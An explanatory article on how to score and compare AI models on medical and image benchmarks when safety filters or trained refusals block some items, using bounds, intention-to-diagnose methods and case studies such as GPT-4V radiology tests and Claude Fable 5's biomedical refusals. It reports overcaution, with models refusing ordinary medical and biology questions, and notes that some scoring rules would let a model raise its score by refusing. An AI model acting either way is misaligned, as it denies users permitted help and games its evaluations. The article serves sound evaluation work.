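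None of these rules measures how the model would have done on the blocked images, but its score on the full set must lie between two limits. The score would be *C* ÷ *N* if it got every blocked item wrong and (*C* + *B*) ÷ *N* if it got every one right. In the example, these worst-case bounds are 60% and 80%.

The gap between the bounds is always *B* ÷ *N*, the share of items blocked. If a filter blocks 2% of the items, the bounds are two percentage points apart and the choice of scoring rule hardly matters. If it blocks half, the bounds are 50 points apart and the benchmark provides little information about the model's ability.

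Answered-only accuracy always lies within the bounds, because it equals the model's overall accuracy if the model would have been right equally often on the blocked images. The bounds don't depend on that assumption or on why the filter blocked particular images, so they hold even when blocking is selective.

These bounds cover the uncertainty caused by blocking on these particular items, but not the uncertainty from testing only a sample of possible images, so they aren't a confidence interval. A simple way to cover both is to calculate a Wilson interval for each bound, then report the lower limit of the lower bound's interval and the upper limit of the upper bound's interval.

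### GPT-4V on 230 radiology images

In *Assessing GPT-4 multimodal performance in radiological image analysis*, Brin, Sorin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V on 230 X-rays, CT scans and ultrasound images from one week in October 2023 at an Israeli hospital's emergency room. They chose clear-cut cases that a first-year radiology resident could typically diagnose. Through OpenAI's API, they asked the model to name the type of imaging, the body part and the disease, or to answer "normal" if there was no disease.

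For some images, GPT-4V replied that it was "unable to provide diagnoses or interpret medical images", or answered "unknown" to some or all of the questions. Brin and colleagues excluded these cases from their accuracy figures. They also published the counts, so readers can recalculate accuracy with these cases included.

| | Imaging type | Anatomical region | Disease or "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|
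| Correct | 221 | 189 | 76 |
| Wrong | 0 | 28 | 140 |
| No answer | 9 | 13 | 14 |
| Published accuracy (answered only) | 100% | 87.1% | 35.2% |
| All-items accuracy (lower bound) | 96.1% | 82.2% | 33.0% |
| Upper bound | 100% | 87.8% | 39.1% |

For the anatomical region question, coverage is 217 ÷ 230, or 94.3%. Multiplying this by the published accuracy gives the all-items figure of 82.2%. Including sampling uncertainty widens the range to 76.7% to 91.4%.

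The three published percentages also come from slightly different sets of images, because the number of missing answers varied with the question. The paper's abstract reports that GPT-4V identified the imaging type "correctly in 100% of cases", but that figure covers only the 221 cases it answered and excludes nine images for which it didn't name any imaging type.

The published counts imply that 10 of the 13 missing answers about anatomical region were for ultrasound images, the type on which GPT-4V was least accurate. Its published accuracy on ultrasound was 60.9% (39 of 64). Across all 74 ultrasound images, its accuracy would be 52.7% if the missing answers were counted as wrong and 66.2% if they were counted as right. If GPT-4V had been as accurate on the missing images of each type as on the others of that type, its overall score would be 86.1%, one percentage point below the published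 figure.

The excluded answers included both refusals and "unknown", which affects the upper bound on the model's score. An "unknown" should count as a failure in a test of ability, because the model had a chance to name the body part and couldn't. The score is 82.2% if all 13 missing answers were "unknown", and could be as high as 87.8% if all 13 were refusals. Brin and colleagues do not give the split, so an evaluator has to use 87.8% as the upper bound.

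The published percentages imply that GPT-4V gave no answer about disease for 5 of the 18 ultrasound images of testicles, compared with 3 of the other 56 ultrasound images. The difference could reflect safety refusals, perhaps because images of genitals made the model more cautious. But it may instead not have known what it was looking at, since it was right about the body part in only 1 of the 15 testicular images for which it named one.

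The disease question also shows that crediting missing answers as guesses can reward refusals. Of the 230 images, 111 were normal, so a program that always answered "normal" would be right 48.3% of the time, well ahead of GPT-4V. Crediting GPT-4V's 14 missing answers at that rate would give it a score of 36.0%, higher than its accuracy on the images it did answer, so it could have raised its score by refusing more often.

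### Should a block count against the model?

Brin and colleagues left refusals out of their scoring, while Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, who used the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz, counted them as not correct.

The case for counting a block as a failure is that the filter is part of what the customer buys, so leaving out the blocked images would make the product look more reliable than it is.

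This argument leads to an absurd result if we treat the score as a measure of ability. Suppose a benchmark contains images of 100 moles, half of them cancerous, and a model has to say which are. A filter blocks 60 of the images, and the model is right about the other 40. Its all-items accuracy is 40%. Tossing a coin would score about 50%, so guessing would rank above a model that was right about every image it saw. If the vendor then removed the filter, the score might more than double even though the model hadn't changed.

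The opposing argument is that a block provides no information about what the model can see, so an evaluator should treat the blocked image as a missing measurement and leave it out. The filter may have stopped the image before the model processed it, just as a hospital courier might lose a scan before a radiologist could read it.

But answered-only accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a product. If the filter blocked 98 of the 100 moles and the model was right about the other two, it would score 100%. A clinic that chose the model for that score would get an answer for only one patient in 50.

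Each argument is right about one question, and the absurd results come from using its score to answer the other. All-items accuracy suits a buyer, but for a claim about ability, the bounds are safer than answered-only accuracy because they show how much the blocked images could change the result. In the first mole example, the bounds are 40% and 100%. They are that far apart because the test provides very little information about how the model would do on the 60 moles whose images were blocked.

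Trained refusals are harder to classify than filter blocks because they come from the model itself. If a model refuses to assess a mole because it misclassifies the photograph as indecent, that is arguably a failure of ability. An evaluator could therefore count trained refusals as wrong and treat only filter blocks as missing. If 15 of the 20 blocks in the original example came from a filter and five were trained refusals, the upper bound would fall from 80% to 75%.

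This rule is reasonable for measuring what the model does under one prompt. But it may understate what the model can do, because a refusal doesn't always mean the model can't read the image. GPT-4V answered 19 more of Lu and colleagues' pathology questions once it had the patient's history. The history made those questions easier, but the earlier refusals probably hid some ability too.

### How medical researchers handled inconclusive tests

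Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests have faced a similar problem for decades. A scan may be too blurred to read, or a blood result may fall between normal and abnormal. Researchers usually report these studies in a 2-by-2 table, which compares positive and negative test results with the presence or absence of disease. The table has no place for a result that is neither positive nor negative, so many researchers left those patients out.

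*Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) combined 22 systematic reviews that had checked how well studies reported inconclusive and missing results. Only 400 of the 1,156 studies (35%) reported them adequately. The rates in individual reviews ranged from 0% to 66%, which may be partly because the reviewers applied the standard differently.

The alternative is a 3-by-2 table, with an extra row for results that are neither positive nor negative. Shinkins and colleagues illustrate it with a study of CT urography, a scan of the urinary tract, as a test for bladder cancer:

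| Scan result | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 130 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 |
| Negative | 8 | 497 |

If we drop the 111 inconclusive scans, the test is correct for 627 of 636 patients, or 99%. If we keep them in the denominator, it is correct for 627 of 747, or 84%. Shinkins and colleagues call the second figure "effectiveness", which is the same as all-items accuracy. They call the share of scans with a clear result (85%) the "test yield", which is the same as coverage.

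The "intention-to-diagnose" approach treats every unclear result as an error. An unreadable scan counts as a false negative if the patient has the disease and a false positive if not. This lowers both sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the test detects) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears). For the urography scans, sensitivity falls from 94% to 88% and specificity from almost 100% to 83%.

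*A 3-by-2 Table with an Intention-to-Diagnose Approach* (Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey, 2012) measured the effect in studies of coronary CT angiography, which uses a CT scan to look for narrowed arteries in the heart. Of the 120 studies it reviewed, 26 gave enough detail to calculate both kinds of table, and these covered 2,298 patients. The *BMJ* published the full analysis the same year.

| Pooled result | Unreadable scans dropped | Intention-to-diagnose |
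|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98.2% | 92.7% |
| Area under the curve | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The area under the curve measures how well a test separates people with the disease from those without it, and 1 is perfect. A likelihood ratio is the number by which a result should multiply a doctor's estimate of the odds of disease. For a positive result, it was about nine when the researchers dropped unreadable scans but only about four when they included them. The difference in sensitivity is also larger than it may look, because the share of patients with narrowed arteries whom the test missed rose from 1.8% to 7.3%.

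Schuetz and colleagues concluded that intention-to-diagnose gives a more realistic picture of a test's clinical potential. Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) disagreed in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*. They argued that dropping unreadable scans doesn't bias sensitivity or specificity if, among patients with the same disease status, whether a scan is readable is unrelated to what it would have shown. In that case, treating every unreadable scan as an error would make the test look worse than it is.

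They supported this with simulated data. When 10% of results were missing at random, intention-to-diagnose underestimated both sensitivity and specificity by about 12% of their true values, while dropping the missing results gave nearly correct estimates. They then reanalysed the 26 heart studies. Dropping the unreadable scans gave a sensitivity of 98.0% and a specificity of 87.4%, compared with 91.7% and 76.2% under intention-to-diagnose. Their own, more complex model gave almost the same figures as dropping the scans.

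The simulations don't settle the dispute, because all of them assumed that results were missing at random. That may not be true of heart scans. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out, unreadable results are especially common where calcium has built up in the arteries, and a scan of a heavily calcified artery might have been hard to interpret correctly even if it had counted as readable. A safety filter may likewise respond to features that also affect how hard an image is to diagnose.

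Intention-to-diagnose is therefore more useful as a lower bound than as an estimate. In *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023) reviewed 110 articles on the available statistical methods. They note that simple rules like this can show the lower bounds of sensitivity and specificity but are very likely to give biased estimates. Most of the more sophisticated methods assume that results are missing at random. A later analysis of heart scans, *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, used intention-to-diagnose and described it as a "worst case scenario".

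A low score under this rule can also reflect equipment that hospitals have since replaced. In another meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing*, intention-to-diagnose lowered CT's scores because of unclear results, most of which came from studies that used older scanners. A hospital with a newer scanner might do better. Similarly, an all-items score for Claude Fable 5 from June 2026 includes blocks by a biology filter that Anthropic narrowed in August.

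### What a doctor would do next

Shinkins and colleagues advise analysing a test according to how doctors will use it, rather than by a single rule for every study. If CT urography replaced the usual first examination of the bladder, patients with inconclusive scans would need a further, more invasive examination, as would patients with positive scans, so Shinkins and colleagues grouped the two together. This gave a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 83%. The share of patients with a "positive" result who had cancer fell from 99% to 58%.

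An evaluator could apply the same reasoning to a skin cancer app. If the app sends every blocked photograph to a dermatologist, a block on a melanoma leads to the right outcome, and a block on a harmless mole leads to an unnecessary appointment. If the app just shows an error, the patient with the melanoma may give up. The same blocks should therefore affect the app's score differently in the two cases. To make this calculation possible, the evaluator should report how many blocked images showed cancer and how many did not.

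Shinkins and colleagues also distinguish *valid* inconclusive results, where the test worked properly but gave no clear answer, from *invalid* ones, where the test failed, for example because a urine sample was contaminated. They would put valid results in the 3-by-2 table and report invalid ones separately, along with their causes. An abstention resembles a valid inconclusive result, because the model processed the image but didn't reach an answer, while a filter block is closer to an invalid one.

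They accept that researchers can drop invalid results when the cause has nothing to do with disease. Researchers in the bladder cancer study excluded five scans after finding that the technical failures were unrelated to whether the patient had cancer. Dropping blocked images would require similar evidence that the blocks were unrelated to how difficult the images were, and the available checks can rarely provide it.

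### What evaluation software does with a block

Many researchers calculate accuracy with ready-made software, which may set the scoring rule for them. In Inspect, the rule depends on how the program records the outcome, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*. A wrong answer, an empty reply or a detected refusal scores zero and stays in the denominator. An item that causes an error is excluded from the denominator if the run continues. The newest version listed in UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) is 0.3.287, released on October 31, 2026.

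By default, Inspect therefore calculates all-items accuracy. But a researcher can use the setting "fail_on_refusal" to record refusals as errors. If the run then continues to the end, those items are excluded from the score and the reported accuracy moves towards the answered-only figure, unless the researcher also turns on "score_on_error", which scores failed items on whatever the model had produced.

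The setting detects only refusals the vendor has labelled as filter blocks. A trained refusal written as ordinary text still counts as a wrong answer. In the example with 15 filter blocks and five trained refusals, Inspect would report 60 ÷ 85, or 71%, which falls between the all-items score (60%) and the answered-only score (75%). A reader who saw only the 71% could not tell how the refusals had been counted.

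Inspect can also label a refusal incorrectly. Some of its scorers look for an answer in a particular format, and if they don't find one, they mark the reply wrong with the reason "invalid_response_format". A sentence such as "I can't assess this photograph" would probably get that label. If the researcher runs each item several times, Inspect by default averages the scores before calculating accuracy. This turns the "no answer" label into an ordinary zero, although the scores for the individual runs keep the label.

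When a second language model judges the answers, it may be blocked too. If the judge fails to return a usable verdict, Inspect leaves the item out of the score. For example, if the model under test correctly describes a genital ulcer but the judge declines to assess the description, the correct answer would be missing from the score, and the log would list the cause as "grader_failed".

VLMEvalKit is an open-source program for testing vision-language models. According to its *Quickstart* guide, it uses a language model as a judge to extract answers if the researcher has supplied an access key, and otherwise searches the reply for "Yes", "No" or an option letter. The guide doesn't explain how the program scores a blocked reply. A search for single letters could mistake a refusal that begins "A dermatologist should examine this" for a choice of option A.

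The same benchmark can also give different results in different software. EvalScope, another evaluation tool, can run tests with its own code or with VLMEvalKit's. According to EvalScope's documentation, the two differ in their prompts, how they extract answers and how the judge works, and researchers should use only one within a comparison.

A quick test shows which rule any of these programs uses, or another common one such as HELM or lmms-eval. The researcher makes up ten replies to four-option questions (six correct, two wrong and two blocked) and runs only the scoring step on them. A result of 60% means the program counts blocked replies as wrong, and 75% means it drops them. A result of 70% probably means it marked one blocked reply as correct. The two blocked replies should be copies of real ones from the service under test, and it is worth repeating the test with an empty reply, a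 written refusal and an error message, because the program may treat each differently.

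## Comparing models that were blocked on different images

Suppose two models take the same 100-image test. Model A answers every question and gets 70% right. A safety filter blocks 20 of the images for model B, which gets 60 of the other 80 right. If the researcher leaves out the blocked images, B's accuracy is 75%, which seems to put it five points ahead.

This comparison is unfair because the two figures come from different sets of images. If A was right about all 20 images that the filter blocked for B, it got 50 of the other 80 right, or 62.5%, well behind B's 75%. If A was wrong about all 20, it got 70 of the other 80 right, or 87.5%, well ahead of B. We therefore can't tell from the published figures which model is better.

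Okonkwo and colleagues compare Claude Fable 5's accuracy on only the items it answered with other models' accuracy on all items, which moves Fable 5 from last place to first on some benchmarks. Scoring every model on only the items it answered would still be unfair if their filters block different images, because a model whose filter removes hard scans would have an advantage over one whose filter removes easy photographs.

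A fairer comparison needs each model's result on each image. Suppose the 100 images are 60 scans and 40 skin photographs, and the filter blocked half of the skin photographs for B:

| Images | Number | A correct | B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 60 | 44 | 42 |
| Skin photographs that B answered | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Skin photographs blocked for B | 20 | 16 | Unknown |

### The common subset

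The common subset is the set of items that every compared model answered, here 80 images. B got 60 of them right (75%) and A got 54 (67.5%), so B leads by 7.5 percentage points.

Because both models saw the same images, the researcher can use a paired test such as McNemar's, which uses only the images that one model got right and the other got wrong. Suppose B alone was right on 14 images and A alone on 8. If the models were equally good, each of these 22 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 would occur about 29% of the time. B's lead could therefore easily be due to chance.

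The result describes only those 80 images. Extending it to the full benchmark assumes that the gap between the models would be the same on the 20 blocked images. A got 16 of those 20 right (80%), so B would have needed 87.5% to keep the same lead. The common subset provides no evidence about whether B could have done that.

### How a third model can reverse the order

The common subset becomes less reliable as more models join the comparison, because a single strict filter can remove images from the test for every model. Suppose the researcher adds model C, whose filter blocks all 40 skin photographs. Only the 60 scans are left, and on those A leads B by 73% to 70%. A and B have not changed any of their answers, but C's filter has removed the photographs on which B did best.

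The subset also shrinks quickly as more models are compared. If each model's filter blocks a random 10% of the items, independently of the others, five models will have about 59% of the benchmark in common and ten will have about 35%. The loss is smaller if the filters tend to block the same images.

Even rare blank answers can remove many questions from a comparison. For *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models 236 questions about language and literature. About 1% of the answers (41 of 4,012) were blank, but they were spread over 39 questions, so only 197 questions had answers from all 17 models. One of the two lowest-scoring models left more than half of the blanks. The records don't show why the answers were blank, so safety filters may not be the cause.

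The ranking hardly changed when Foster and colleagues restricted their main comparison to questions that every model had answered. The first eight places stayed the same, and no score moved by more than 1.3 points. They point out that this method can lower a model's score, because it discards a good answer whenever another model failed to respond.

Evaluators can also drop models instead of items. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) needed a complete table of scores for eight models, but 158 of the 3,000 scores were missing. The largest complete table that kept every type of measurement had only five models and 62.5% of the scores. Most of the missing scores came from cut-off replies or answers that couldn't be analysed, not from safety filters, but an evaluator comparing a very strict model with others would face the same choice.

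Older models' scores can also change when newer models are tested. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, at first excluded items that no model had answered. It restored some of these items once a newer model answered them, and they then counted against all the older models. The older models' scores moved by up to about 1.4 points, although repairs to two items caused part of that change.

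Comparing two models at a time avoids some of these problems. The researcher can compare A with B on the 80 images both answered, and use a separate subset for each of the other two pairs. C's filter then doesn't affect the comparison between A and B. But the three results may not form a consistent ranking, since each comes from a different set of images.

### Counting blocks as misses

If the researcher keeps all 100 images and counts each block as a miss, A leads by 70% to 60%. A alone is right on 24 images and B alone on 14, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.14. This lead could also be due to chance, but on the common subset B leads instead.

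A larger benchmark wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because both findings would be true. With 1,000 images in the same proportions, both tests would give *p*-values below 0.001. One would show that B was better on the images both models answered, and the other that A gave more correct answers overall.

Counting blocks as misses treats no answer the same as a wrong answer. That is reasonable for comparing services under the settings their customers would use, but not for comparing the models' ability, because B never answered 16 of the 24 images that count in A's favour. A very small *p*-value might mean only that one vendor has a stricter filter.

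Foster and colleagues provide a real example of two models changing rank, although the cause was not a safety filter. In a second run with reworded questions, Ministral Reasoning failed to produce readable text for 35.5% of its prompts. With these failures scored as zero, it got 19.3% of the available marks, against 27.9% for its sister model, Ministral Instruct. When the researchers dropped the failures and compared the two on the 199 questions for which Reasoning had given at least one readable answer, Reasoning was slightly ahead, 29.8% to 28.3%.

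### Bounds on the difference

Instead of choosing a score for the blocked images, the researcher can calculate how far they could move the difference between the models. The lowest possible lead for A assumes that A would have got all its own blocked images wrong and B would have got all of its blocked images right. The highest assumes the reverse:

lowest lead = (A's correct answers − B's correct answers − B's blocks) ÷ all items

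highest lead = (A's correct answers + A's blocks − B's correct answers) ÷ all items

In the example, A's lowest possible lead is (70 − 60 − 20) ÷ 100, or −10 percentage points, and its highest is (70 + 0 − 60) ÷ 100, or +10 points. The range includes zero, so either model could be ahead. A would certainly lead on these images only if its correct answers outnumbered B's correct answers and blocks combined.

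Like the bounds for one model, these bounds hold whatever the reason for the blocks, but they widen faster as more images are blocked. Their width is A's block rate plus B's, so if two filters each block 15% of the images, the range is 30 percentage points wide, even if both block the same images.

A wide range can be more informative if the report also gives the point at which the models' order would change. B would have overtaken A by getting more than 10 of its 20 blocked images right. That seems likely, because B was right on 75% of the images it answered and A did not do noticeably worse on the blocked ones. This reasoning favours B, but it is a judgement about unseen answers and should be reported as one.

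The researcher can also use a bootstrap to account for the limited number of images. A program draws 100 images at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates both bounds. It does this thousands of times. The final range runs from the 2.5th percentile of the lower bounds to the 97.5th percentile of the upper bounds. For A and B, that is roughly −20 to +22 points.

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well language models predict people's survey answers, used this method for 270 comparisons. Each one measured whether a model's predictions improved when it received different information about the same 430 people. For every missing answer, the researchers assumed the smallest possible error and then the largest. The resulting bounds excluded zero in 256 comparisons, but only 102 differences were still clear after the researchers also allowed for the limited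 number of people. When they had left out the missing answers, they had found 117 clear differences, 15 of which were no longer clear under the stricter method.

### Weighting by item type

Weighting lets the images a model answered stand in for similar ones that a filter blocked. The researcher divides the images into types and gives each answered image a weight of 1 divided by the share of that type the model answered. B answered every scan, so each scan has a weight of 1. It answered half of the skin photographs, so each one it answered has a weight of 2. B's estimated score is then 42 + (18 × 2) = 78 out of 100, compared with A's 70.

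This assumes that B would have done equally well on the blocked and answered photographs, and A's results give some reason to doubt it. A got 16 of the 20 blocked photographs right but 10 of the 20 that B answered, so the two groups probably differ in some way that the label "skin photograph" doesn't capture. The blocked photographs may be easier here, but they could be harder in another benchmark.

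*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) presents a more sophisticated version for systems that withhold some predictions. Its "doubly robust" method first uses each item's features to predict how well a system would do on it. It then corrects these predictions using their weighted errors on the items the system answered.

In a simulated test of the method, two classifiers would have been 86% and 74% accurate if they had answered everything. On the items they did answer, their accuracies were 86% and 81%, which reduced the apparent gap from 12 points to 5. With flexible statistical models, the method's 95% intervals missed the true gap in about 5% of runs, the intended rate. With simple linear models, they missed it in every run. An evaluator who chose an unsuitable statistical model could therefore get a precise but wrong answer.

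The method requires data to be missing at random. Choe and colleagues show that this holds if the test items are independent of the system's training data, because whether the system withholds an answer can then depend only on the input. But the input is the whole image. If a researcher has recorded only the image type and body site, weighting by those features can still leave a bias, because the filter may respond to other details in the image. Many medical benchmarks are also public and may have been included in a model's training data, in which case the test items would not be independent of it.

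Weighting also requires every kind of image to have some chance of being answered. If a filter blocked all 40 skin photographs, there would be no answered ones to weight, and if it let one through, that one would be given the weight of all 40. Content filters are likely to cause this problem because they may block the same kind of image every time. When this happens, the researcher should compare the models only on the remaining types, or return to the bounds.

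### Four AI products and 16 urology images

A small medical study published in October 2026 shows how much the handling of refusals can affect a comparison between models. In *An Exploratory Study*, Yudovich, Mainer and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-4o, Grok 2.0 beta, Gemini 1.5 and Microsoft's Copilot on 16 urology images, four each of X-rays, ultrasound, CT and MRI. They used the public web versions between May 1 and 10, 2025.

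The researchers first asked each product to identify the type of scan and describe the findings. They then added a red arrow beside the main finding and asked what it indicated. One researcher scored each interpretation from 1 (completely incorrect) to 5 (a complete description that included the main finding).

ChatGPT and Grok responded to every image. Copilot refused four: ultrasounds of a kidney stone, a normal bladder and a swollen kidney, and an MRI of a kidney mass. Gemini refused all 16. The refusals were content-policy messages, although the images were public and contained nothing that identified a patient.

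Yudovich and colleagues compared ChatGPT, Grok and Copilot on the 12 images that all three interpreted. They repeated the analysis on all 16 images, scoring each of Copilot's refusals as 1, the lowest score. The *P*-values below come from a Friedman test, which ranks the products on each image and checks whether the ranks differ more than chance would explain.

| | 12 shared images | All 16 images, refusals scored 1 |
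|---|---|---|
| Without arrows | *P* = 0.004 | *P* < 0.001 |
| With arrows | *P* = 0.15 | *P* = 0.007 |

When the images had arrows, there was no detectable difference between the products on the shared images, but there was a clear one once refusals counted. ChatGPT had scored 5 on all four images that Copilot refused, so comparing only the shared images removed some of ChatGPT's best results. It also left only one of the four ultrasound images, so Copilot's filter largely limited the comparison to X-rays, CT and MRI.

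The researchers conclude that excluding refusals understates the practical gap between the products. That is right for someone choosing a product. But scoring Copilot's refusals as 1 automatically put it last on all four added images, so the lower *P*-value isn't evidence that Copilot reads images badly.

The study publishes every score, so readers can also calculate bounds. The averages below treat the steps of the five-point scale as equal, which is only roughly true.

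| Average over 16 images | ChatGPT | Grok | Copilot, refusals scored 1 | Copilot, refusals scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without arrows | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| With arrows | 4.3 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

ChatGPT would have outperformed Copilot even if Copilot had interpreted all four refused images perfectly. Grok would also have outperformed Copilot on images without arrows, but Copilot could have done slightly better than Grok on images with arrows.

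Gemini refused every image, so including it in the ranking would have left no images shared by all the models. The researchers excluded it even from the version of the comparison that gave refusals the lowest score. Copilot, which refused a quarter of the images, therefore finished last of three. If Gemini's refusals had counted in the same way as Copilot's, Gemini would have scored 1 on every image and finished below Copilot.

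The study is too small to establish which product was better at reading urology images. The grader knew which product had written each reply and what the correct finding was, and nobody else checked the scores. Each product had one attempt at each version of each image, and the version without an arrow always came first. The products have also changed a great deal since May 2025.

### Emotional images and two different filters

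*Visual Affect Analysis* shows on a larger scale what happens when filters block different images, though it is not a medical study. The researchers asked models which emotion a picture would mainly cause in an average person, and compared the answers with ratings from real viewers. They used 692 photographs from the IAPS collection, 504 from the NAPS collection and 480 AI-generated images.

In October 2025, GPT-4.1 blocked 34 of the IAPS photographs, all of which showed nudity or erotic scenes. Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked 58 from IAPS and 15 from each of the other collections. It blocked sexual images as well as images of corpses, mutilation, severe wounds and animal carcasses.

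The published scores for GPT-4.1 and Gemini covered only the images each had processed. The score is a weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for each emotion and gives more weight to emotions that occur more often. The researchers then rescored other models on the images that GPT-4.1 had processed, and separately on those that Gemini had processed. This changed the ranking of the top models on IAPS.

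| Model | Published IAPS score | Score on Gemini's 634 images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 66.8 |
| Qwen-VL-2.5 72B | 65.3 | 68.2 |
| Qwen-VL-2.5 7B | 64.7 | 67.9 |

The rescoring moved Gemini from first to third of the 11 models, behind two open Qwen models that had answered everything. The researchers say that only statistically tied models changed places, and the margins of error do overlap heavily. The rescoring is therefore good evidence that Gemini had no established lead, but not that either Qwen model was better.

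Selective blocking probably raised Gemini's published score. Viewers had rated "surprise" as the main emotion for 61 of the photographs, and all the models did poorly on this category. Gemini blocked 19 of those 61 (31%), compared with 8% of IAPS overall. Leaving out the same photographs raised the Qwen models' scores by about three points.

Gemini's filter also affected a comparison between two models that had blocked nothing. On the full NAPS collection, Qwen 72B led InternVL 38B by 80.4 to 79.7. On the images that Gemini had processed, InternVL led by 80.2 to 80.1. Both gaps are tiny, but leaving out the images Gemini had blocked reversed the order of the two models.

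Comparing two models on the same images can also show a larger gap than their published scores do. Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model that blocked nothing, scored 68.5 on all of IAPS, 1.6 points above Gemini 2.5 Flash's published score. On the 634 images that both processed, it led by 4.9 points (*p* < 0.001).

Not every model answered every image in these restricted sets. The counts for each emotion imply that GPT-4.1 blocked at least four photographs that Gemini answered, so GPT-4.1's score on "Gemini's 634 images" can cover at most 630 of them. A fair comparison of the two would include only images that neither model blocked.

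### When to call one model better

In the original example, the choice of method determines which model comes out ahead:

| Treatment of blocked images | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common subset | 67.5% | 75% | B |
| Counted as misses | 70% | 60% | A |
| Worst-case bounds | 70% | 60% to 80% | Unclear |
| Weighted by image type | 70% | 78% | B |

An evaluator should call one model better only if it ranks higher under every defensible way of handling the blocked items. The order of A and B depends on how those items are handled, so the evaluator should report that the benchmark does not establish which model is better.

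The bounds are the best first check because they are the strictest. If A's lowest possible score is higher than B's highest, A will also lead on the common subset, when blocks count as misses, and under any weighting that assigns blocked answers a success rate between 0% and 100%. The evaluator then only needs to check that the lead is too large to be explained by the limited number of images. For example, if A had got 85 right instead of 70, B could not have come out ahead on this benchmark, whatever was assumed about its 20 blocked images.

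If the bounds overlap, the evaluator may still be able to rule out the extreme cases. Suppose B would overtake A only if it had got at least 19 of its 20 blocked images right, but it got only half of similar images right. Such a high score would be hard to defend as an assumption, so the evaluator could reasonably call A better and explain why. The evaluator should set the standard for such exceptions before seeing which model the exceptions would favour.

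A narrower claim needs fewer checks. In the example, A's service returned more correct answers than B's, but B was more accurate on the 80 images both models answered. Neither result justifies the broader claim that A or B is better at reading medical images.

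## A worked case: Claude Fable 5 on eight biomedical benchmarks

In July 2026, Okonkwo and colleagues compared four models on eight biomedical benchmarks. Claude Fable 5 refused almost 2,000 questions. The paper's main claim is that Fable 5 matches or beats the other three models on every benchmark once the refused questions are left out. Readers can check this claim against the published counts, which confirm it on only some of the benchmarks.

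### Four models and eight benchmarks

The researchers tested Fable 5, two older Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5, all through their vendors' APIs. GPT-5 was not OpenAI's latest model; *AusClinBench* tested GPT-5.6 in the same month. Each model received each item once, in a single message without worked examples, and did not use extended thinking. A program, rather than a language model, scored the replies against a fixed answer key.

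The program recorded a refusal if the API's stop reason indicated one or if the text matched a list of refusal phrases. Fable 5's refusals were distributed as follows:

| Benchmark | Task | Items | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical licensing exam questions | 1,273 | 222 (17.4%) |
| PubMedQA | Yes, no or maybe, from a research abstract | 1,000 | 200 (20.0%) |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist exam questions | 2,450 | 305 (12.4%) |
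| RareBench | Ten likely rare diseases, from a list of symptoms | 1,122 | 1,115 (99.4%) |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist exam questions with clinical images | 400 | 32 (8.0%) |
| PathVQA | Open questions about pathology images | 171 | 71 (41.5%) |
| VQA-RAD | Open questions about scans | 179 | 0 |
| SLAKE | Open questions about scans | 250 | 0 |

The other three models refused at most 0.4% of the questions on any text benchmark. However, Opus 4.8 refused 7% of the questions on SLAKE, where Fable 5 refused none.

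### What Fable 5 refused

On MedQA, Step 1 questions, which cover basic science such as anatomy and pharmacology, made up 92.3% of the questions that Fable 5 refused but only 45.1% of those it answered. These shares imply that it refused 205 of the 679 Step 1 questions (30%) and 17 of the other 594 (3%).

MedXpertQA's image set shows a similar pattern. Of the 32 refusals, 20 were in the "Basic Science" category, which had a baseline share of 13.6%. If that share also holds for the answered questions, Fable 5 refused 20 of 70 basic-science items (29%) and 12 of the other 330 (4%). Many of the refused questions described a patient but were really about a mechanism, such as how a drug acts on a receptor. PathVQA showed no such pattern, and its refusals included purely descriptive questions.

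A medical setting alone did not seem to trigger the refusals. On July 12 and 13, *AusClinBench* tested Fable 5 on 137 scored questions about Australian rules on matters such as billing, prescribing and vaccination. The model declined one, and at most two others are missing from its score.

Okonkwo and colleagues considered whether Anthropic's biology classifier was blocking far more than the company had described or some undisclosed safeguard was responsible. The first explanation now looks much more likely, because Anthropic said in August that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The API's refusal category could have provided direct evidence, but the paper does not list it among the logged fields.

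### The RareBench refusals

RareBench had the highest refusal rate, and the paper's explanation relies on figures from the wrong run. When the researchers resubmitted the 1,115 refused items in plainer wording, Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them, so rewording recovered only 9.3%.

The researchers concluded that the type of disease was the strongest influence. They based this on refusal rates for the four collections that make up RareBench, which they attributed to the original prompt:

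| Collection | Cases | Refusal rate | Implied refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 99.7% | 622 |
| LIRICAL | 369 | 85.4% | 315 |
| HMS | 82 | 48.8% | 40 |
| MME | 40 | 85.0% | 34 |
| Total | 1,115 | 90.7% | 1,011 |

The totals match those of the second run, which used the plainer wording, so the rates show which cases became answerable when the wording changed. Disease type could have made little difference under the original prompt, because Fable 5 refused all but seven of the 1,122 cases.

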